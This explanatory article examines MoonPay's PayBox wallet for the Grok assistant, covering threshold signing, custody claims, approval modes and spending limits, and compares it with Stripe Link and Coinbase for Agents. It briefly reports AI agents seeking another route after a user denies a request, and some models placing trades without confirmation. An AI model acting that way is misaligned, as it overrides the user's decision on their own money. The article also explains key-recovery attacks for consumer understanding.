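This example of threshold signing has small numbers to make it easier to follow. It uses Schnorr signatures, a simple kind closely related to Solana's. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing each result by 23 and keeping the remainder, so 25 becomes 2.

Two computers, A and B, jointly control a wallet:

1. Each computer picks a secret share of the key. A picks 5 and B picks 12. The private key is 5 + 12 = 17, but neither computer ever works this out.
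2. For each transaction, each computer also picks a fresh secret number, its share of the "nonce". A picks 3 and B picks 9, which makes the nonce 12.
3. Both computers derive a number called the challenge from the transaction. Here it is 4. A different transaction would normally give a different challenge.
4. Each computer multiplies its key share by the challenge and adds its nonce share. A gets 3 + 4 × 5 = 23, which becomes 0. B gets 9 + 4 × 12 = 57, which becomes 11.
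5. The computers add these partial signatures. The sum, 0 + 11 = 11, completes the signature.

A computer that held the whole key would calculate 12 + 4 × 17 = 80, which also becomes 11. The two methods agree because multiplying each share by 4 and then adding gives the same result as adding the shares and then multiplying by 4. So A and B have signed with key 17 without combining their shares.

The nonce hides the key. Without it, A would send 4 × 5 = 20, and anyone could divide by 4 to find A's share. Each signature also needs a new nonce. If A and B used 12 again with a challenge of 6, the second signature would be 22. Subtracting the first signature would leave 11, which is twice the key modulo 23, so the key must be 17.

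The network can check the signature without knowing the key. A publishes 2⁵ = 32 and B publishes 2¹² = 7, both modulo 47. (Powers of 2 modulo 47 repeat every 23 steps, so their exponents can be added modulo 23.) Multiplying 32 by 7 gives the wallet's public key, 36. The same steps turn the two nonce shares into a public nonce of 7. The network then checks that 2¹¹ equals 7 × 36⁴, and both are 27 modulo 47.

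Anyone could find 17 here by trying every number, but real keys have more than 70 digits, which leaves far too many possibilities to try. Real systems also need safeguards against a dishonest participant, such as making both computers commit to their nonce shares before either sees anything about the other's. They don't always require every share. *TSSHOCK* (Nguyen, 2023) explains that a scheme can have *n* shares and need any *t* of them to sign.

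Ethereum's signatures are harder to split because the formula multiplies two secrets, the key and a number based on the nonce. If each secret is the sum of two shares, the product includes one computer's share of the first secret times the other computer's share of the second, which neither can calculate alone. The computers need an extra protocol to multiply numbers they are hiding from each other, and designers can make mistakes in it. Nguyen published instructions for attacking wallets of this kind. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited a threshold-signing library from Silence Laboratories in 2023 and found serious flaws that could have let an attacker destroy keys. Silence Laboratories fixed them.

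PayBox needs both kinds of signature because it supports Solana and Ethereum. MetaMask's *Embedded Wallets MPC Architecture* describes a system that produces both, so this is feasible. MoonPay hasn't said which protocols PayBox uses.

### What MoonPay has disclosed

MoonPay says PayBox splits each key across secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read. Whoever runs an ordinary server can read its memory, so splitting a key between two such servers would not protect it from someone who runs both.

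AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes one way to combine enclaves with threshold signing. The enclave encrypts its key share before saving it, and a separate service allows decryption only after the enclave has proved which program it is running. An employee who copied the stored file couldn't read it. MoonPay hasn't said whether PayBox does this.

Enclaves can fail, though. Trail of Bits' *A trail of flipping bits* (2023) describes an attack in which someone who controls the machine around an enclave gradually recovers the private key by altering an encrypted key share bit by bit. The firm has since advised using enclaves as an extra layer of defence around a threshold protocol that would be secure without them.

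PayBox's key-management technology comes from Sodot, a company founded in 2023 that MoonPay bought in April 2026. The Paypers' *MoonPay acquires Sodot and launches institutional platform* reported that Trail of Bits, NCC Group and Halborn had audited Sodot's platform. The platform also had a SOC 2 Type 2 certification, which Pulse 2.0's *MoonPay Acquires Sodot And Launches MoonPay Institutional To Serve Financial Institutions* attributed to EY. This type of certification covers how well a company's security controls worked over a period and is not a review of its cryptography.

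Sodot's audits are good evidence that it took security seriously, but they came before PayBox launched, and the reports do not appear to be public. PayBox also adds parts that could fail separately, including the passkey check, the rules for each assistant and the connection to Grok. MoonPay has not announced an outside audit of these parts. MoonPay also overstated Sodot's record. It wrote in the PayBox release that Sodot's technology "secures more than $50 billion in assets", but reports of the acquisition give $50 billion in transactions, a total that can count the same dollar many times.

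Some competitors publish much more about their design. MPCVault, another wallet company, gives the location of every share:

| | PayBox | MPCVault |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | Not disclosed | 3 |
| Shares needed to sign | Not disclosed | 3 |
| Location of the shares | Secure enclaves, operator not disclosed | The user's device, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure |
| Enclave technology | Not disclosed | AMD SEV and Intel SGX |

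MPCVault holds two of the three shares, but it can't sign without the one on the user's device. Nobody outside MoonPay can check whether the same is true of PayBox. If MoonPay runs all the enclaves, the claim that "no single party can sign alone" depends on the enclaves keeping MoonPay itself out. If an independent company runs one of them, MoonPay would also need that company's help to sign. MoonPay sells Sodot's technology to institutions as software they host themselves, on several clouds if they like. MoonPay may well host the software for PayBox, but it hasn't said so.

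The blockchain doesn't show how many key shares were used to sign a PayBox transaction. In a multisig wallet, which has several separate keys, the network enforces how many keys must sign. With a split key like PayBox's, the shares are coordinated outside the blockchain and the network receives one ordinary signature, as MoonPay's *What is an MPC wallet* explains.

### Does the user's passkey hold part of the key?

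The passkey probably does not contain or unlock a key share. MoonPay has not said that it does, and describes the passkey as a way to approve transactions and verify identity.

In autonomous mode, PayBox can sign a transaction while the user is asleep and their phone is off, so enough key shares to sign must be on machines that work without the user. MoonPay could use a different arrangement for people who approve every transaction, but it would be simpler to keep all the shares on servers and have software there check for a valid approval before signing.

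If PayBox works like that, the user's protection against MoonPay depends on that software. Anyone able to replace it with a version that skips the check could sign without the user, even though the key stayed split. Well-designed enclaves can withhold their shares from altered software, but someone must still be able to install legitimate updates. MoonPay hasn't said who can install them for PayBox or how many people must agree.

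Even if a phone holds no complete key, an attacker who has compromised it and can unlock the user's passkey, for instance by learning the phone's PIN, could presumably approve a transaction as the user. MoonPay's claim that a compromised phone would not let an attacker move funds may therefore not hold in that case.

### Is PayBox really self-custodial?

In its explainer on AI payments, MoonPay suggests that a company is a custodian if it can move your funds without you, "whatever the page calls it". This is a good test, though regulators may use a different definition. MoonPay says it can't move users' funds without them, so PayBox is non-custodial by this test if the design works as described. But a wallet can be labeled non-custodial even when the user doesn't hold the keys. Circle, the company behind USDC, sells wallets that it classes as non-custodial, and for one type, the keys are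 on computers that Circle hosts and the user controls the keys through a credential.

MoonPay's second test is whether a complete private key exists anywhere, and it says none does for PayBox. This can't always be true, because MoonPay also lets users export their private key from the PayBox dashboard. To export key 17 in the toy example, something has to add 5 and 12. Silence Laboratories' *Export Key* explains that in the company's own product, the user's software fetches the server's encrypted share, combines it with the user's share and recovers the full key. The company warns that the guarantees of the split key "are lost" after that. MoonPay hasn't said where PayBox combines the shares.

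Importing a wallet raises a similar problem because the complete key existed before PayBox split it. Anyone with an old copy on a laptop or a piece of paper can still move the money. It would be more accurate for MoonPay to say that PayBox doesn't need a complete key to sign.

In practice, the self-custody claim still depends on key export. Without it, a user could move tokens only as long as PayBox kept signing transactions. A user who exports the key can load it into another wallet and carry on without MoonPay, which is presumably why MoonPay's terms recommend that users export or back up their keys. But a thief who finds the backup can move the tokens without a passkey or PayBox's approval, and disconnecting Grok wouldn't prevent this. The user would have to create a new wallet and move the tokens there before the thief took them.

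### If MoonPay freezes an account, closes or is hacked

MoonPay can freeze a PayBox account. Its help pages present this as a service for users who think someone has broken into their account, but its terms also let MoonPay refuse to produce a signature, or restrict or close the account, without notice. MoonPay may also suspend service because a court or another authority requires it, or for no reason.

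Freezing an account doesn't freeze the tokens, which remain on the blockchain. A user who has already exported their key could still move them from another wallet, although doing so might break a court order. Other users might be unable to move their tokens, because MoonPay hasn't said whether keys can be exported during a freeze. Whether a court could make MoonPay hand over a user's tokens, and not just stop signing transactions, would depend partly on the wallet's undisclosed design. If MoonPay really can't sign alone, it would need someone else's cooperation to obey such an order. The companies that issue USDC and PYUSD can also freeze those tokens at a particular address, whoever has the key.

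A shutdown would be similar to a freeze, but could be permanent. MoonPay does not promise in its terms that PayBox will stay available, and does not explain in its help pages how users would get their keys if PayBox closed. Customers usually get some warning of an orderly closure but might get none before a sudden bankruptcy or a long outage, so it is safer to export a key beforehand.

If signing needs more than one key share, stealing one should not be enough for an attacker to sign a transaction. The greater danger is an attack on something the shares have in common. If one company runs all the enclaves on the same hardware, a single flaw or set of stolen administrator passwords could expose every share. MPCVault uses two clouds and two enclave technologies to avoid this. An attacker might also target the export function or the software that checks approvals instead of the shares themselves.

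### Account recovery

A user who loses the phone that holds their passkey may still have the passkey on another device if Apple, Google or a password manager has synchronised it. Otherwise, MoonPay tells users to follow "the standard PayBox recovery flow" from when they set up their account, but does not describe that flow.

MoonPay's terms are inconsistent about whether it can help users recover private keys. The general section on wallets says MoonPay may hold encrypted backup materials and may be able to help recover a private key "in some circumstances". The PayBox section says MoonPay can't recover, reset or reconstruct private keys or key shares, and that losing access to a passkey or share may mean losing the assets permanently. The PayBox section takes priority where the two conflict, so users can't count on MoonPay's help.

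The two sections might both be accurate if MoonPay can restore access to an account but can't rebuild a key. A user could then register a new passkey, and the existing shares would keep working. Other wallets keep a spare share in case one is lost. Alchemy's *What is a multi-party computation (MPC) wallet* describes a common arrangement in which any two of three shares can work together. The user's device holds one share, the service provider holds another, and the third is a backup. If the device is lost, the other two can create a replacement share.

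Any recovery method that works after users have lost all their own means of access has to rely on something held by someone else. For instance, if an emailed code were enough to register a new passkey, anyone who broke into the email account could take over the wallet. This is a good reason for users to check PayBox's recovery steps before putting much money in it.

### Passwords and identity documents

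PayBox handles "secrets" differently from wallets. Secrets include passwords, identity documents and API keys, which are codes that give software access to an online service. Grok receives a signature or a transaction hash when it requests a wallet transaction, but when it requests a secret, MoonPay returns the secret itself in readable form if the user's rules allow it. Users can require approval before PayBox releases a secret.

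In a comparison with saved cards, MoonPay's explainer wrongly describes what PayBox stores as "nothing the agent can read". PayBox is designed to stop the agent from reading wallets and cards, but not secrets.

Once Grok receives a password, the password is in SpaceXAI's systems as well as PayBox's. Revoking Grok's access stops further requests but doesn't erase what Grok has already read. The user can change a password, but can't easily change a passport number or date of birth. A wallet's private key or recovery phrase would be the worst thing to store as a secret, because Grok could then read what threshold signing is supposed to keep from it.

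### Where the tokens go

Self-custody covers only what is in the wallet. New tokens from a swap arrive there and are controlled by the same key, but once the user pays a merchant, the merchant has the money.

When a user lends USDC, it goes into Kamino's contracts, the Solana programs that run the pool. The wallet's key then controls only a claim on that USDC. Splitting the key into shares doesn't protect the USDC from Kamino's own risks or a borrower's collateral from liquidation.

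A freeze could therefore cause a borrower to lose collateral, as well as delay their transactions. If MoonPay stops signing for someone who has borrowed USDC against SOL, they can't use PayBox to repay the debt or add collateral, but liquidators can still take the SOL if its value falls too far. With an exported key, the borrower could open the same wallet in other software and repay the loan through Kamino directly.

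## How does a user approve a transaction, or let Grok act alone?

A user controls Grok's access to PayBox through a grant, which lists the wallets and secrets Grok may use and the operations it may request. The grant can also restrict spending, merchants, networks and contracts, and it determines when PayBox must ask the user for approval.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user tells Grok to send 40 USDC to a friend's address. According to MoonPay's main help page, this is what happens:

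1. Grok sends PayBox the operation, which here would include the token, amount, network and address.
2. PayBox checks that the request came from an assistant the user has connected.
3. PayBox compares the request with Grok's grant.
4. If the grant allows the request to run without asking, PayBox executes and logs it. Otherwise, PayBox tells Grok that approval is pending and sends the user a notification on their phone or the web.
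5. The user reviews the details and approves or denies the request with a passkey.
6. If the user approves, PayBox executes the operation as submitted, logs it and returns the result to Grok.

If the user doesn't respond, the request times out and Grok can't proceed. MoonPay hasn't said how long the timeout is. An ordinary Solana transaction expires about a minute after software prepares it, so PayBox probably finalises the transaction after the user approves. In that case, "exactly the approved operation" means the same token, amount and recipient, but not identical data.

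After a user denies a payment, Grok might submit a slightly different request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that AI agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. A user who no longer wants the payment can reduce this risk by also telling Grok so in the chat.

### How PayBox recognises Grok

Grok users never see the client key described in MoonPay's help pages. They sign in to PayBox through OAuth, which normally gives the assistant an access token to send with each request. The token presumably does the same job as the client key, or PayBox may create a client key without showing it to the user. Paddle (2026), a billing company, made a similar change to its server for AI assistants in August. Its customers used to create a key and paste it into the assistant's settings, but now they authorise access in a browser.

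Grok's connection to PayBox is a kind of session, because Grok can keep sending requests without the user signing in again. MoonPay's claim, in its explainer on AI payments, that there is "no session for an attacker to capture" is therefore true of passkey approvals but not of this connection. If the user approves every transaction, someone who stole the token could only trigger approval requests, but in autonomous mode the thief could spend money within the limits.

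### What the approval screen shows

MoonPay lists these details:

- the assistant making the request
- the wallet or other credential it wants to use
- the merchant, web domain or destination address
- the amount and currency, for payments
- the network, contract, function and value, for wallet operations
- the name of any secret, and whether the assistant would receive it in readable form
- the time when the request expires

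The fifth item may be hard to interpret. A function is an action that a contract, or blockchain program, can perform. On Ethereum and similar networks, "value" usually means the amount of the network's own token sent with a transaction, which is zero when someone swaps PYUSD. If PayBox uses the word this way, a user could see a value of 0 while approving a $100 swap. PayBox may well translate these fields into plain language, but MoonPay hasn't published a picture or description of the screen that would settle this.

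### What the passkey proves

When a user registers a passkey, their device creates a public key and a linked private key. PayBox receives the public key, while the private key stays on the device or in a password manager that syncs it. These keys are separate from the wallet's keys.

To request approval, PayBox sends the user's device a random number called a challenge. The device asks for a fingerprint, face or PIN, then signs the challenge together with the website's address and a note that it has checked the user. PayBox verifies the signature with the public key. Grok can't produce this signature because it doesn't have the private key. A fake website can't get a usable one either, because the signature would contain the wrong address.

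PayBox can prevent a signature from being reused by accepting each challenge only once and recording which request it belongs to. If Grok changes the 40 USDC to 400, or replaces the friend's address, it has to submit a new request, and the old signature doesn't match the new challenge. Alternatively, PayBox can calculate the challenge from the transaction details, so that changing the details changes the challenge. MoonPay hasn't said which method PayBox uses, but either would support its claim that approvals apply only to the operation the user saw.

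The device's own prompt usually shows only the website's name, so the user depends on PayBox's screen for the amount and recipient. A valid signature shows that someone able to unlock the passkey approved the request, possibly without reading it.

### Which modes can Grok users choose?

MoonPay's July press release names two approval modes, while its help pages name three:

| Help pages | Press release | When the user has to approve |
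|---|---|---|
| Always approve | Always Ask | Every time |
| Approve above limit | Not mentioned | When a request is above the limit or outside the defined scope |
| Autonomous within policy | Autonomous | Not for each operation, if it is within the grant |

Solana Compass's article on the Grok launch repeats the two modes from the press release. MoonPay's Grok announcement mentions passkey approval and user-defined limits but doesn't name any modes. The help pages give the same modes for every assistant, so Grok users probably get the same choice. The press release may have treated the middle mode as a form of Autonomous, since both let the assistant make some transactions alone.

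If Grok exceeds a limit in the middle mode, PayBox asks the user for approval. In autonomous mode, PayBox presumably rejects the request. However, MoonPay states on its page about agent connections that "high-risk operations will still trigger your approval". MoonPay doesn't define high-risk operations there or say whether this exception applies in autonomous mode.

MoonPay hasn't announced a default mode, and there may not be one, since users choose a mode when they set up an assistant. In its explainer, MoonPay calls approval for every transaction "the sensible default" for products of this kind and recommends starting in the strictest mode. It's still safer to check the setting before making a first request.

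It is also unclear whether one assistant can have different modes for different wallets. MoonPay's press release describes permissions for each credential, but its FAQs say users set the mode for each assistant. Someone who wants Grok to spend freely from a small wallet but never from their savings would be safer leaving the savings wallet out of the grant.

### How much could Grok spend without asking?

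MoonPay mentions spend limits but doesn't say whether they apply to each transaction or to a period of time. Roberts gives the only concrete example, reporting that users could restrict PayBox to purchases under $100. That limit applies to each purchase and doesn't cap total spending, so an assistant could still make many $99 purchases.

Other companies describe their spending limits more specifically. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a cap on the total value that can leave its agent wallet in any 24-hour period, with an extra approval step for transactions that would exceed the cap. Fireblocks lists a limit per purchase and an overall budget as separate controls.

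Suppose PayBox does offer a daily limit and a user sets it to $200. A faulty instruction then causes Grok to make unwanted payments for three days before the user notices. The most it could spend depends on how the limit works:

| Limit | Most Grok could spend in three days |
|---|---|
| $200 in any 24-hour period | $600 |
| $200 per calendar day | $800, if the payments start late on the first day |
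| $200 per transaction | The whole balance |

In the second row, a 72-hour period starting late on Monday covers parts of four calendar days. In the third row, one payment an hour would total $14,400 if the wallet held that much. A user who doesn't know which kind of limit PayBox applies can still cap the loss by keeping only a small balance in the wallet.

A list of approved recipients would restrict where the money could go, though the maximum would still be $600. If the list contained only an airline and the user's other wallet, most of the money might be recoverable. Circle lets owners of its agent wallets allow or block specific recipients. PayBox's grants can restrict merchants, networks and contracts, but MoonPay doesn't mention a list of recipient addresses.

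Restricting which contracts Grok can call isn't a full substitute for restricting whom it can pay. On Ethereum, sending PYUSD means calling PYUSD's own contract with the recipient's address. If a user allows that contract so that Grok can pay one friend, Grok could use it to pay anyone, unless PayBox also checks the address.

Spending limits also may not count permissions to spend tokens later. Many Ethereum services ask a user to let a contract take tokens from their wallet, sometimes without a maximum. Granting this permission moves no tokens at first, so a limit that counts only outgoing tokens would count it as zero. Circle's recipient rules also cover these permissions for USDC and EURC, its euro stablecoin. MoonPay hasn't said how PayBox treats such permissions, or whether swaps and deposits in Kamino count towards a spending limit.

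A user has to approve a change to any of the limits with their passkey, so Grok can't raise its own limit, even if someone has tricked it. Circle confirms each new rule with a code sent by email, which is weaker protection if the assistant can read the user's inbox. Grok can search Gmail through one of xAI's built-in connectors, so a passkey is the better choice here.

### Does every authorisation cover only one action?

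MoonPay's press release says that "every authorization is scoped to a single action and cannot be reused". MoonPay's Neeraj Prasad told The Block, more narrowly, that each passkey approval is valid for only one transaction. This fits approve-every-time mode, in which the user signs a separate challenge for each payment.

In autonomous mode, the user approves the settings once with a passkey, and Grok can then make any number of transactions that fit them. The passkey signature can't be reused, because it authorised only one change to the settings. But the permission it gave Grok stays in place, and MoonPay doesn't mention an expiry date.

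MoonPay's explainer leaves out autonomous mode when it compares AI payments with autopay. It says permission for autopay lasts until the customer cancels, while permission for an AI payment is "one action, then expired". Autonomous mode is closer to autopay, except that Grok also chooses what to buy. The explainer also says that someone who takes over a user's AI account can request transactions but can't approve them, but in autonomous mode they wouldn't need to approve them.

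Elsewhere in the explainer, MoonPay acknowledges that autonomous mode is "only as safe as the caps you set on it", which is more accurate than the single-action claim. MoonPay also offers both modes for lending through Kamino.

### How carefully do people read approval requests?

Having to approve each transaction protects users only if they notice the bad ones. No published research seems to exist on PayBox users, but several 2026 studies of similar decisions suggest that people miss a lot.

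The closest evidence on everyday purchases is an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight routine actions through and asked about the rest. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money and three other categories.

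Two of the unrequested actions were purchases. These are the shares of people who approved them when asked:

| Purchase | Approved every action | AI model screened actions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |

People in the first group averaged about eight seconds per decision. In the third group, 31 of 35 chose "ask" for spending money, but most of those people then approved the unrequested purchases. Setting rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11 without making people stricter about the ones that remained. These results are a reason for caution about PayBox's middle mode, since fewer requests may not lead people to pay closer attention.

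The experiment was limited because participants weren't spending their own money, and some may have thought travel insurance was a good idea. Yan also recruited part of the third group later, without random assignment. The three designs differed in several ways, so the results can't show which feature made people approve more.

People seem to pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests from a coding assistant. Only 13.6% blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

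Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects. PayBox users will rarely see 50 requests in a sitting, so the 17% figure is more relevant, and people may take more care with their own money. Anthropic also found that its customers reject only 3% of ordinary permission requests but 39% of the plans its assistant proposes. People may therefore look more closely at requests that involve a real decision, such as a payment.

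The details of a crypto wallet request are also hard to understand. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. When asked to sign something, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few checked the network or the expiry time. Respondents found function names hardest to understand, and PayBox includes the function on its approval screen.

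Qin and Duan then showed 30 people eight simulated requests from the wallet MetaMask. Forty per cent agreed to sign a phishing request, while 43% agreed to sign a request for a suspicious contract and 43% an ordinary request for permission to spend tokens. Participants rated a request for unlimited spending as the riskiest of the eight, but 40% still agreed to sign it. With so few participants, the exact percentages are unreliable, but people clearly had trouble telling dangerous requests from normal ones.

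In a third study, with 128 participants, those who saw plain-language explanations and warnings identified risky requests more accurately than those who used the ordinary wallet screen, and found the task less demanding. A PayBox request that reads "Send 40 USDC to this address, which you have never paid before" would probably be more useful than one that shows the name of a contract and function.

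Tiresome approval requests also encourage people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and some did so to avoid hundreds of requests per session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative in commercial agents is often an AI reviewer that users have little control over. PayBox's fixed limits are more predictable than an AI reviewer, but a $50 payment can be within the limits and still not be what the user wanted.

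Most people are probably best off approving every transaction themselves and keeping only a small balance in the wallet, to limit the loss when they approve the wrong one.

### Revoking access and checking the log

A user can revoke Grok's access from the PayBox dashboard at any time, which immediately stops Grok from making requests and leaves other assistants connected. PayBox's account settings also have a kill switch that disconnects every assistant at once, which MoonPay recommends using if someone may have broken into the account. Deleting the connector in Grok may not fully cut off access, because PayBox could still accept the old token if someone had copied it.

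Revoking Grok's access doesn't undo what it has already done. A Kamino loan stays open, and a contract with permission to take tokens keeps that permission until the user cancels it on the blockchain. An order Grok has already placed to buy a token at a target price might also still go through. In its explainer, MoonPay advises people to ask any provider what happens to a transaction already under way when they revoke access, but for PayBox it says only that revocation is instant.

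PayBox logs every request, approval, denial and timeout, along with every credential it issues. Each entry records the assistant, the wallet or secret, the details of the operation and the outcome. MoonPay describes the log as append-only, meaning new entries can't replace old ones. Users can read the log in the dashboard, and PayBox emails them the events.

In autonomous mode, those emails may be the first sign of a problem. With a limit of $200 in any 24-hour period, a user who reads them every evening and revokes access at the first unwanted payment would usually lose at most $200. The loss could reach $400 if Grok spent another $200 after the first $200 stopped counting toward the limit. The log might not show why Grok made a payment, because MoonPay doesn't list the conversation among the data it records. The user would have to find the chat in Grok and compare its time with the payment's.

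## How does it differ from Grok's other ways to spend and trade?

Grok Bot users gained access to Link on 28 August 2026, three days before PayBox came to Grok. Link is a wallet from the payments company Stripe that stores people's cards and bank details for online shopping. Stripe has confirmed that it helps power Grok Bot's payments. A third service, Coinbase for Agents, lets Grok trade in a user's account at the crypto exchange Coinbase.

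Link is for ordinary shopping, Coinbase is mainly for trading, and PayBox is mainly for moving crypto from a wallet the user controls, so the three services overlap less than their marketing might suggest.

| | PayBox in Grok | Link in Grok Bot | Coinbase for Agents in Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can buy | Crypto, and goods or services from merchants that accept x402 | Goods and services from most online shops | Crypto, futures and US stocks, plus data from selected providers |
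| Who holds the funds | The user, in a wallet that MoonPay calls self-custodial | The user's bank or card company | Coinbase |
| What the user must approve | Each transaction or only the limits, depending on the mode | The amount of every purchase | Grok's permissions, when connecting it |
| Spending controls | Limits the user sets, which MoonPay has not fully described | The approved amount, and a daily limit that Link sets | Limits per order and per 24 hours, if the user sets them |
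| Countries | Worldwide except sanctioned countries, with more exclusions for Kamino | Five at most | Those where the user is eligible for Coinbase's Advanced Trade |
| Disputes | Nobody can reverse a transfer, but the recipient may agree to a refund | The merchant, then Link or the user's bank | No route in the documentation for agents |

### Shopping through Link

Suppose a user asks Grok Bot to buy a $35 book. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, describes a flow for AI agents in general, which Grok Bot presumably follows:

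1. Grok Bot finds the book, goes to the checkout and works out how the shop takes payment.
2. It sends Link a "spend request" with the amount, the shop's name and an explanation of the purchase for the user to read.
3. The user approves or denies the request with a passkey, Face ID or Touch ID.
4. Link places a hold for $35 on the user's card or bank account and gives Grok Bot the number of a single-use card.
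5. Grok Bot enters that number in the shop's payment form, and the shop charges the final price.

Grok Bot can read the single-use number but not the user's real card number. Once the single-use number has been used, a thief who found it in an old chat couldn't pay with it. Stripe still advises developers to save these numbers to a file, because they could otherwise remain in chat transcripts and logs. Some shops that already accept Link can take a payment token from the agent instead of a card number.

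If shipping raises the price to $41, Grok Bot has to request the new total and the user has to give approval again. Link can then raise the amount available on the same card, though this doesn't always work. The user has 30 minutes to respond to a request, according to Stripe's guide, but Link's FAQ lists 30 minutes in one answer and 10 in another.

The user approves an amount, which doesn't guarantee that they get the right product. If Grok Bot puts the wrong edition of the book in the basket at the same price, the single-use card will still work. The explanation on the approval screen may not reveal the mistake, because Grok Bot writes it and could repeat the mistake. PayBox has a similar weakness when it pays a merchant, since its approval screen lists the merchant and the amount but not necessarily the goods.

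Link has no equivalent of PayBox's autonomous mode. When Stripe launched the agent wallet, Hill wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that the company planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without asking. According to its FAQ in late November, Link still required the user's approval for every purchase. The FAQ also described a daily limit, which varies with the agent and the user's purchasing behaviour and which Link will not increase.

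The user's money stays in their bank account or on their credit line until they buy something. In some cases Stripe pays the merchant with a separate payment method and the user reimburses Stripe, according to Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026). A user who pays this way doesn't receive their own card's rewards or other benefits.

Stripe's FAQ lists the agent wallet as available in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore, but its developer guide lists only the United States and Canada. The guide may be out of date, or the rules may differ between agents. When Meta added Link to its own agent, Muse, in September, only US consumers could use it. Neither of Stripe's lists includes the United Kingdom or any EU country, so many people who can use PayBox can't use Link with Grok Bot. Moving to a supported country doesn't help, because availability depends on the country where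 the user created the Link account.

Link tells users who want a refund to contact the merchant first. If that fails, they have 120 days to ask Link to refund a charge that was duplicated, fraudulent, made without their approval, or made after they disconnected the agent. Link refunds at most $500 per transaction. Users can instead dispute the charge with their bank or card company, but Link won't review a charge that is already in dispute there.

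Link doesn't refund purchases where the agent chose the wrong product or merchant. It directs those complaints to the company that runs the agent, which for Grok Bot is SpaceXAI.

### Musk's photograph of a credit card

In October 2026, Elon Musk described giving Grok Bot a photograph of a credit card. This gives the agent the real card number, which Link withholds in the flow that Stripe documents.

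A photo of a card usually shows the number, expiry date and holder's name, and sometimes the security code. With all of these, Grok Bot could pay repeatedly at any shop that accepts the card, without sending Link a spend request and with no spending limit except the card's own. The bank might ask the cardholder to confirm some payments, but many online purchases go through without confirmation.

Access given through the photo would also be harder to revoke. When a user disconnects an agent from Link, any remaining single-use cards expire. The user can delete an uploaded photo, but Grok Bot might have already copied the card number into a file or a shop's saved payment details. To be sure the old number couldn't be used, the user would have to ask the bank for a new one.

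A photograph of the card works in countries where Link's agent wallet isn't available, and the user keeps the card's rewards. These advantages seem minor next to the risk of giving a reusable card number to an agent with its own browser and files.

### Trading through Coinbase

Coinbase for Agents connects an assistant to the user's account on the Coinbase exchange. If Grok buys SOL there, Coinbase adds it to the user's balance and keeps the private keys. The user doesn't have to manage a wallet or hold SOL for network fees before trading, but they depend on Coinbase to let them trade or withdraw. With PayBox, they could export the key and use another wallet.

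Coinbase launched the service on 11 June 2026, more than two months before PayBox reached Grok. Its current documentation lists more than 900 crypto trading pairs, US futures and eligible US stocks, and some customers can also trade international derivatives. Users can choose how much freedom to give an assistant. In *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*, Riley (2026) described users asking for a single recommendation, setting up one trade a day for a week, or letting the assistant run a whole strategy.

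Coinbase is simpler to set up in Grok than PayBox. Coinbase provides a button that opens a new Grok chat with the setup request already sent, and Grok then shows a built-in button for connecting to Coinbase. PayBox users have to paste in a server address. Coinbase also names Grok Bot as a supported product, which MoonPay has not done for PayBox.

Coinbase's spending limits are much clearer than PayBox's. A user can set a maximum for each order and another for all orders in any 24-hour period. With limits of $100 and $300, Grok could place three $100 orders in a day, and Coinbase would refuse a fourth. Setting a limit to zero pauses all of Grok's orders.

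Orders have no cap unless the user sets one. Coinbase calculates an order's value, excluding fees, when Grok submits it, so a purchase at the market price can cost slightly more than the limit. The limits don't apply when Grok closes a position, converts one currency to another or moves money between the user's own portfolios.

At launch, Coinbase compared the service to giving an agent a gift card instead of a bank account. The comparison is fair if the user creates a separate portfolio for Grok, puts only a small amount in it and restricts Grok to that portfolio, as Coinbase recommends. It fits less well if Grok has access to the main account. Separate portfolios work only for ordinary crypto trades, so someone who wants Grok to trade US futures has to let it use their default portfolio.

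Coinbase doesn't document a passkey check for each order. In its tests, Claude's web version previewed the order and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order without asking. Some weaker models chose the wrong trading pair, such as ether priced in dollars instead of USDC. Coinbase hasn't published results for Grok, so users can't assume it will ask first. Even if it does, a question in the chat protects users less than PayBox's approval screen, because the assistant might not ask every time.

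An assistant can't withdraw crypto or cash from Coinbase. Grok might buy the wrong token or sell at a bad time, but it can't send the user's savings to a stranger's address. The exception is payments of up to 5 USDC each to data providers that Coinbase has selected, for market research and similar services. An assistant could make several of these payments, and Coinbase doesn't enforce a user's instruction to spend no more than $1 in total.

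The ban on withdrawals means Grok can't use Coinbase for Agents for much of what people might want from PayBox, such as paying a friend, depositing USDC in Kamino or booking a restaurant. But for someone who only wants to buy and sell well-known tokens, the ban is a good reason to prefer Coinbase to PayBox in autonomous mode.

*Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account* (Daodu, 2026) concluded that Coinbase's safeguards leave most of the risk with the user. Coinbase's documentation supports this, since it makes users solely responsible for reviewing and authorising what their agent does and doesn't explain how to dispute a trade the agent got wrong. Instead of listing supported countries, it states that the user must be eligible for Advanced Trade, the Coinbase service that carries out the orders.

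### How many people use these services?

The best figures are for Coinbase. On 25 September, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, named Grok as the top AI program among the exchange's "agentic traders". Daodu (2026), in *Grok Dominates Coinbase's AI Trading with a 60% Share*, reported the exchange's breakdown for 14 to 21 September:

| Source of AI-agent trading on Coinbase | Share |
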